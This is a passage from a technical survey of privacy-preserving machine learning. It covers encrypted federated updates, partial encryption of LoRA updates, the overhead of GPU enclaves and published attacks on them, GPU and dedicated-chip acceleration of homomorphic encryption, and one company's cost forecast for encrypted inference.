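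The parties' encryption usually takes longer than the server's additions. *Chem* uses stored ciphertexts to cut the time needed to encrypt local models by 67 to 87%.

The main weakness is that the parties have to decrypt the combined result to continue training. With two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from the result and read the other's exactly. With more parties, individual updates are harder to separate, but Sav and colleagues point out that the combined model can still reveal information about the data. In the simplest arrangement, all parties also share one secret key, so a server that gets it from any of them can read everyone's updates. Splitting the key among the parties prevents this.

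### Encrypting part of an update

Some devices would struggle to encrypt the changes to every weight in a large model. *SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) encrypts only the columns of the LoRA matrix A that are expected to reveal the most. It scores each column by the size of its weights and of the inputs that pass through it. The participants agree on a common set of columns through the server, which learns how the columns rank but not their scores. For a model with 3 billion parameters, each participant encrypted between 0.125% and 0.5% of the columns.

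LoRA also changes what the server computes, because averaging A and B separately gives the wrong result. If one participant has B = 1 and A = 2 and another has B = 3 and A = 4, the average of the products is (2 + 12)/2 = 7, but the product of the averages is 2 × 3 = 6. The server therefore multiplies each participant's unencrypted B by the partly encrypted A and averages the products. This takes one multiplication by unencrypted numbers, so N = 8,192 is enough.

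In a test with 10% of the parameters encrypted, encryption with CKKS took 262 seconds over five rounds, compared with 15,375 seconds for a system based on Paillier. The ciphertexts took up 1.9 GB instead of 5.3 GB. The paper's headline savings, up to 99.8% of encryption time and 94.9% of traffic, come from similar comparisons in which both systems encrypt the same share of the parameters, so they reflect the benefit of packing many numbers into each CKKS ciphertext rather than of encrypting fewer numbers.

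Liu and colleagues encrypted only one column and tested the readable part with DAGER, an attack that reconstructs training text from updates. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how many words of short film reviews it recovered.

| Texts per batch | No protection | Slight random noise | One encrypted column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 84 | 66 |
| 8 | 81 | 59 | 0 |
| 16 | 42 | 29 | 0 |

With four texts per batch, the attack still recovered most of the words. The zeros may not mean the update is safe, because DAGER checks whether each word in the vocabulary fits the update exactly, and one missing column disrupts that check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the main components of the update hardly change, so an attacker might succeed by leaving the hidden column out of the check. Full encryption protects every column regardless of the attack, and the small overhead of addition makes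 it practical for many LoRA updates.

### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave computes on decrypted data but denies the server's operator access to it. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine with a key that the operator doesn't have, and the GPU blocks outside access to its memory. Before sending data, the customer checks an attestation, a signed report that the chips are genuine and run the expected software.

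*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs.

| Job | Effect of the enclave |
|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | usually about 1% less throughput or none, at worst 6.5% |
| 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs | 1.5% less throughput |
| The same model, eight GPUs | about 3% less throughput |
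| The same model, eight GPUs, short answers of 256 tokens | 14% less throughput |
| One GPU, unadapted software | 34 to 39% less throughput |
| Training, eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 11 to 13% more time per step |

Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from encrypting the commands and data that the processor and the GPU, or two GPUs, exchange. Sending one command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a synthetic test with about 180 commands per step, the enclave made each step take 2.4 times as long, but only 4% longer when the software bundled the commands into one. Software that hasn't been adapted to the enclave also makes the GPU wait while each new token is sent to the processor. Training slows down more than inference because the GPUs exchange more data. Training steps with 8-bit arithmetic took 24% longer.

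Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses of 13 to 27% on the newer B300 with default settings. Changing one scheduling setting raised the enclave's throughput for a 27-billion-parameter model from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They report a remaining loss of about 1% compared with an unprotected system on the same, slower schedule, but the enclave was still 9% slower than the fastest unprotected setup, which reached 4,522 tokens per second. Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and most of the B300 figures come from single runs.

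Even a loss of 39% is small next to Bel-0's roughly 290-fold slowdown for a single user. The enclave's weakness is that the customer has to trust the companies that make the chips and write their firmware. Biderman, Narayan and Ré acknowledge this in *Mind the Trust Gap* for their own prototype on Nvidia and AMD hardware. With several GPUs, the customer also has to trust the operator's software for the links between them, which attestation doesn't yet cover, as Yin and Wang found.

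The hardware also has to withstand attacks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, defeated Intel's and AMD's enclaves with physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, and could also pass Nvidia's attestation while running jobs without protection. Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside the scope of its enclaves. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access and uses only software to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors. Side channels, such as timing and memory access patterns, can also leak data from an enclave that otherwise works as designed.

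An enclave therefore suits customers who trust the data centre's operator to guard the machines but want protection from other tenants and remote administrators. It is a poor choice for customers who want protection from the operator itself.

### Which option fits

Of these options, only enclaves prove that the other side computed correctly, because their attestation covers the program as well as the chips. The table assumes that everyone follows the protocol.

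| Who holds the data | Who has to be online | Whom the data owners trust | Option | What others can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | Only the server | Nobody else | Homomorphic encryption throughout | Sizes and timing |
| One owner | The owner and the server, throughout | Nobody else | The owner refreshes ciphertexts or computes activation functions | Sizes and timing |
| A customer, with a model that belongs to the server | Both, for every layer | Nobody else | Homomorphic encryption with secret sharing or oblivious transfer | The customer learns the network's layout |
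| One or more owners | Two to four outside servers | Enough of the servers not to collude | Secret sharing among the servers | Everything, if enough servers collude |
| Several owners | All owners, for every refresh | Nobody else | Homomorphic encryption with a split key | Nothing until the owners decrypt the model together |
| Several owners who can train locally | All owners, once per round | The other owners not to give the server the key | Encrypted addition of updates | The combined update, plus any part that the owners leave readable |
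| One or more owners | Only the server | The chip makers and whoever guards the machines | Hardware enclave | Everything, if someone breaks the enclave |

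## What GPUs and dedicated chips change

A customer who can't stay online and won't trust a chip maker has to keep the whole computation under homomorphic encryption. Faster hardware can still shorten the wait, but how much depends on what slows an ordinary processor down.

### Operations per byte

Ordinary processors have no instruction for multiplying modulo a prime, so software builds each modular multiplication from several ordinary instructions. Each output of the number-theoretic transform also depends on all N inputs, so the processor can't finish one part of a polynomial before fetching the rest.

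The data are also too large for the cache, the small fast memory on the processor chip. With N = 131,072 and 35 primes, one ciphertext takes up 73 MB, while the largest cache that de Castro and colleagues could find in 2021 held 40 MB. The processor therefore has to keep fetching data from main memory. Their model gives these totals for one rotation, nearly all of which is key switching:

| Item | Amount |
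|---|---|
| Modular additions and multiplications | 1.53 billion |
| Polynomials read from memory | 0.65 GB |
| Polynomials written to memory | 0.61 GB |
| Evaluation key read from memory | 0.30 GB |

Dividing 1.53 billion operations by 1.56 billion bytes gives an arithmetic intensity of 0.98 operations per byte. Multiplying two unencrypted 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations on 12 MB of data, or about 170 operations per byte, because it uses each number many times. In key switching, the server uses each number in the evaluation key only once, and the step that multiplies the digits by the key performs one operation for every seven bytes it moves.

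*FIDESlib* (Agulló-Domingo, Vera-López and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a 12-core desktop processor that can read 81 GB per second. At that rate, moving 1.56 GB takes 19 milliseconds. The cores could do the arithmetic in about the same time if each completed two modular operations per clock cycle. Making them any faster would save no time, because the data would still take 19 milliseconds to move. Adding two ciphertexts is mostly data movement, and in these tests it took 8.4 milliseconds on 24 threads, slightly longer than the 7.8 milliseconds on one.

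De Castro and colleagues concluded that faster arithmetic alone would make little difference. They reordered the steps of bootstrapping to reuse data still in the cache, which raised bootstrapping's arithmetic intensity by up to 3.2 times.

### What GPUs gain

A GPU has faster memory and more arithmetic units than an ordinary processor. The RTX 4090 reads about 1 TB per second, 12 times as much as the desktop processor above, and its peak rate of integer operations is 19 times as high. The table compares GPUs with ordinary processors running many threads. All three jobs in it use N = 65,536.

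| Job | Processor | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshing 32,768 values, 9 levels left (2025) | 12.2 s, 24 threads | 0.146 s, RTX 4090 | 83× |
| Refreshing 32,768 values, 10 levels left (2026) | 1.18 s, 36 threads | 0.024 s, B200 | 49× |
| One update of logistic regression, with a refresh (2025) | 7.2 s, 24 threads | 0.169 s, RTX 4090 | 43× |

The 83-fold speed-up is several times what the hardware alone can explain, so the software must have left much of the processor's capacity unused. In their November 2026 paper, Agulló-Domingo and colleagues made the processor version of functional bootstrapping 3.3 to 5.1 times faster than the standard OpenFHE library. Their GPU version was still 33 to 71 times faster than the improved processor version running on 36 threads.

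Larger speedups usually come partly from better software. *Cheddar* (Kim, Choi and Ahn, 2024) reports classifying a small image with ResNet-20 in 1.50 seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 2,271 seconds for an earlier CPU implementation. That is about 1,500 times faster, but another GPU library had already cut the time to 8.58 seconds on the same type of GPU. Jayashankar and colleagues have since reached 1.05 seconds on an A100 and 0.456 seconds on the newer B200.

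They also ran larger models on texts of 128 tokens:

| Model | One B200, encrypted | Eight B200s, encrypted | One B200, unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 28.3 s | 8.8 s | 0.005 s |
| Llama 3 8B, up to the first token of the answer | 241 s | 43 s | 0.02 s |

Bel-0 does the second job in under five seconds on eight B200s, so software still makes a large difference on identical hardware.

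GPUs shorten the customer's wait for an encrypted result, but they also speed up unencrypted models. Unencrypted BERT-Base took 0.5 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.005 seconds on a B200, which is 100 times faster. On one B200, encryption still makes BERT-Base more than 5,000 times slower.

### What limits GPUs

GPUs multiply 32-bit integers, so they build each 64-bit product from several smaller ones. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues count 23 to 38 instructions for a 64-bit modular multiplication, depending on the method, compared with 6 to 10 for a 32-bit one. Primes below 2³⁰ fit in 32-bit words, but a single prime of that size allows only a small scale and therefore low precision. Cheddar avoids this by using two small primes for each level.

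Launching each small GPU program, called a kernel, also takes time, and one functional bootstrapping in FIDESlib uses 2,000 to 3,300 of them. With small rings, each kernel runs for only about four microseconds, and the CPU can take longer to launch the kernels than the GPU takes to run them. Recording the sequence once and replaying it with a single command cut one refresh from 16.5 to 7.2 milliseconds. Jayashankar and colleagues instead merge kernels automatically, and need 472 for a refresh, compared with 1,490 in Cheddar.

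With these savings, memory bandwidth doesn't always limit speed. In Agulló-Domingo and colleagues' tests, the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation-class GPU, was faster than the B200 in most configurations, even though the B200 has much faster memory.

Memory also matters for large models. The packed weights of Llama 3 8B would take up 112 TB in Jayashankar and colleagues' layout, because packing repeats numbers many times. Storing each repeated pattern once reduces this to 982 GB. That is still more than one GPU can hold, so the program loads each layer's weights from the server's main memory while the GPU processes the previous layer. Llama ran 12 times faster this way than when the GPU's standard software handled the transfers.

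Speed grows more slowly than the number of GPUs, because the GPUs have to exchange data during the computation. Eight B200s ran Llama 5.6 times as fast as one, but refreshed a single ciphertext only 1.9 times as fast.

### Dedicated chip designs

A chip built only for homomorphic encryption can have thousands of modular multipliers and enough memory to keep the most-used data next to them. Most published designs exist only as simulations.

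F1, an early design, had 18,432 modular multipliers but was meant for small rings. At N = 16,384, it could refresh only a ciphertext that held a single number. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) calculated in *ARK* that if F1 were enlarged for N = 65,536, its multipliers would be busy at most 9 to 13% of the time during the two steps of a refresh that move numbers between coefficients and slots, even with memory that delivered 3 TB per second. The multipliers would otherwise sit idle while evaluation keys and encoded constants were loaded, which total 6.4 GB for the larger step.

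ARK addresses this with 512 MB of memory on the chip and two changes to the algorithm:

- It reuses evaluation keys. To get a ciphertext rotated by 1, 2 and 3, a server normally loads three keys of 120 MB each. ARK rotates by 1 three times, so it needs only one key.
- It generates constants on the fly. The chip loads each constant's remainders modulo one prime and computes the remainders for all the other primes itself. This adds about 30% more computation to the moves but saves far more time in loading.

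Together, these changes avoid 88% of the memory traffic in the larger move and raise its arithmetic intensity from about 1 to 11 multiplications per byte. Kim, Lee and colleagues note that the changes wouldn't help ordinary processors or GPUs, which have too little on-chip memory to keep a key for reuse.

CraterLake, the successor to F1, uses a modified form of key switching that needs much less key data, according to *Practical Solutions in Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. It also regenerates the random half of each key from a short seed, just as a server can regenerate the random half of a freshly encrypted input. SHARP, a 2023 design, uses 36-bit words. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the word length, so a 36-bit multiplier needs about a third of the area of a 64-bit one.

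The next table compares simulated chips with measured GPU times. FAST and WHET are more recent designs.

| Hardware | Evidence | One refresh, N = 65,536 | ResNet-20, one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 | measured | 14.5 ms | 0.456 s |
| Eight B200s | measured | 7.5 ms | 0.298 s |
| ARK | simulated | – | 0.125 s |
| FAST | simulated | 1.38 ms | – |
| WHET | simulated | 0.915 ms | – |

On average across their benchmarks, Jayashankar and colleagues' eight GPUs were as fast as the simulated CraterLake chip and 2.3 times slower than ARK. A single chip that beats eight GPUs would be a big step forward, but these benchmarks are small enough to suit the chips. The chips' schedule of operations is fixed in advance and, according to Jayashankar and colleagues, they can't run models that exceed their memory, such as Llama 3 8B.

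### Chips that exist

Intel demonstrated a working chip, Heracles, at a conference in February 2026. The company developed it over five years under DPRIVE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to daily.dev, the chip has 64 computing cores in an eight-by-eight grid and 48 GB of fast memory. Three synchronised streams of instructions let it move data while it computes.

3DTested reports that the Heracles chip, running at 1.2 GHz, was 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Xeon processor at the mathematical operations used in homomorphic encryption. In a live demonstration, it checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, compared with 15 milliseconds on the Xeon. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes instead of 17 days.

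These factors are for individual operations, so they don't show how fast Heracles would run or train a neural network. In the FIDESlib tests, the RTX 4090 multiplied two ciphertexts 140 times faster than 24 processor threads and 375 times faster than one thread. Heracles is probably faster than that GPU, but the processors, software and parameters used in the tests differ too much to estimate the gap. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls Heracles a proof of concept and notes that few customers have encrypted workloads for it to speed up.

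Several start-ups, including Niobium Microsystems, Fabric Cryptography, Cornami and Optalysys, are developing competing hardware. In November 2026, Agulló-Domingo and colleagues wrote that no dedicated chips were commercially available yet.

FPGAs are reprogrammable chips that are already on sale, so using them avoids the expense of manufacturing a new chip. *FAB* (2022) presents an FPGA accelerator for training logistic regression and reports performance competitive with the dedicated designs of the time.

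### Whether training catches up with inference

Training and inference use the same additions, multiplications, rotations and refreshes, so faster hardware speeds up both. Refreshes take up a larger share of the time in training, so the gap between training and inference narrows only if the hardware speeds up refreshes more than the other operations.

Logistic regression is the usual training benchmark for accelerators. The version in *BTS* (2021), another simulated design, makes 30 updates on batches of 1,024 small MNIST images. The FIDESlib test instead used 45,000 loan applications with 25 features each, in batches of 1,024, and refreshed after every update:

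| Part of one update | One processor thread | RTX 4090 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the refresh | 1.56 s | 0.023 s | 68× |
| Refresh | 14.7 s | 0.146 s | 101× |

At these speeds, a pass through the data takes about 7 seconds on the GPU and 12 minutes on one thread. The refresh sped up more than the other steps, but it still takes 86% of the time.

Training the digit network from earlier sections in batches of 32 took about 100 times as much work per image as inference, and refreshes made up 80% of the training work. If refreshes became 101 times faster and everything else 68 times faster, training would be far quicker, but it would still take about 80 times as long per image as inference.

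Mihara's training run, which included a hidden layer, was about 50 times faster on the RTX 4090 than on 12 processor threads. This speedup is in the same range as those for refreshes alone.

Benchmarks of single operations can be misleading. In simulation, ARK had 2,353 times F1's multiplication throughput, a measure that includes the time for refreshes, but trained logistic regression only 18 times faster. F1's throughput is so low because it can refresh only one number at a time. The logistic regression benchmark also leaves out most of the backward pass and the stored activations involved in training a deep network. Pirillo and Colombo's three-hidden-layer network needed 214 GB at its peak, more than four times the memory of Heracles. A chip with too little memory would have to keep reloading that data, which could widen the gap between training and inference again.

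### Belfort's forecast for 2029

Belfort plans to release a model designed for encrypted computing in 2027, followed by dedicated hardware. De Poorter, its chief executive, says the goal of the hardware is to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029, though this is the company's forecast for its own product. Belfort launched a hardware accelerator in 2025, as Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025) reports, but Bel-0 runs on Nvidia GPUs.

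Whether the goal is realistic depends on how busy the in-house machine is, because its owner also pays for idle hours. The table compares the tokens per dollar of a company running Llama 3.1 8B on one B200, at an assumed $5 per hour, with Bel-0's present 150 and the 2,800 that Belfort expects from sharing GPUs.

| In-house use | In-house tokens per dollar | Improvement needed over Bel-0 now | Improvement needed over Belfort's estimate |
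|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens per hour | 2,000 | 13× | none |
| 1 million tokens per hour | 200,000 | 1,300× | 71× |
| Full load, 358 million tokens per hour | 72 million | 480,000× | 26,000× |

Sharing GPUs might be enough for a machine that sits idle most of the day. But a company with so little work could rent a smaller GPU for an 8-billion-parameter model, which would make sharing harder to justify.

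At a million tokens per hour, Belfort would need a further factor of 71 beyond its estimate. The simulated ARK is 3.6 times faster than one B200 on ResNet-20, so a chip with a similar advantage and the same hourly price would leave a factor of about 20. The rest would have to come from cheaper chips, fewer refreshes, and models that need less work under encryption. In-house hardware will also get cheaper by 2029.

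Serving many customers on one chip would also require more memory, because a chip with Heracles's 48 GB could hold only one customer's evaluation keys at a time. Belfort would have to shrink the keys, generate more of their content on the chip, or load them fast enough that switching between customers doesn't use up the time the chip saves.
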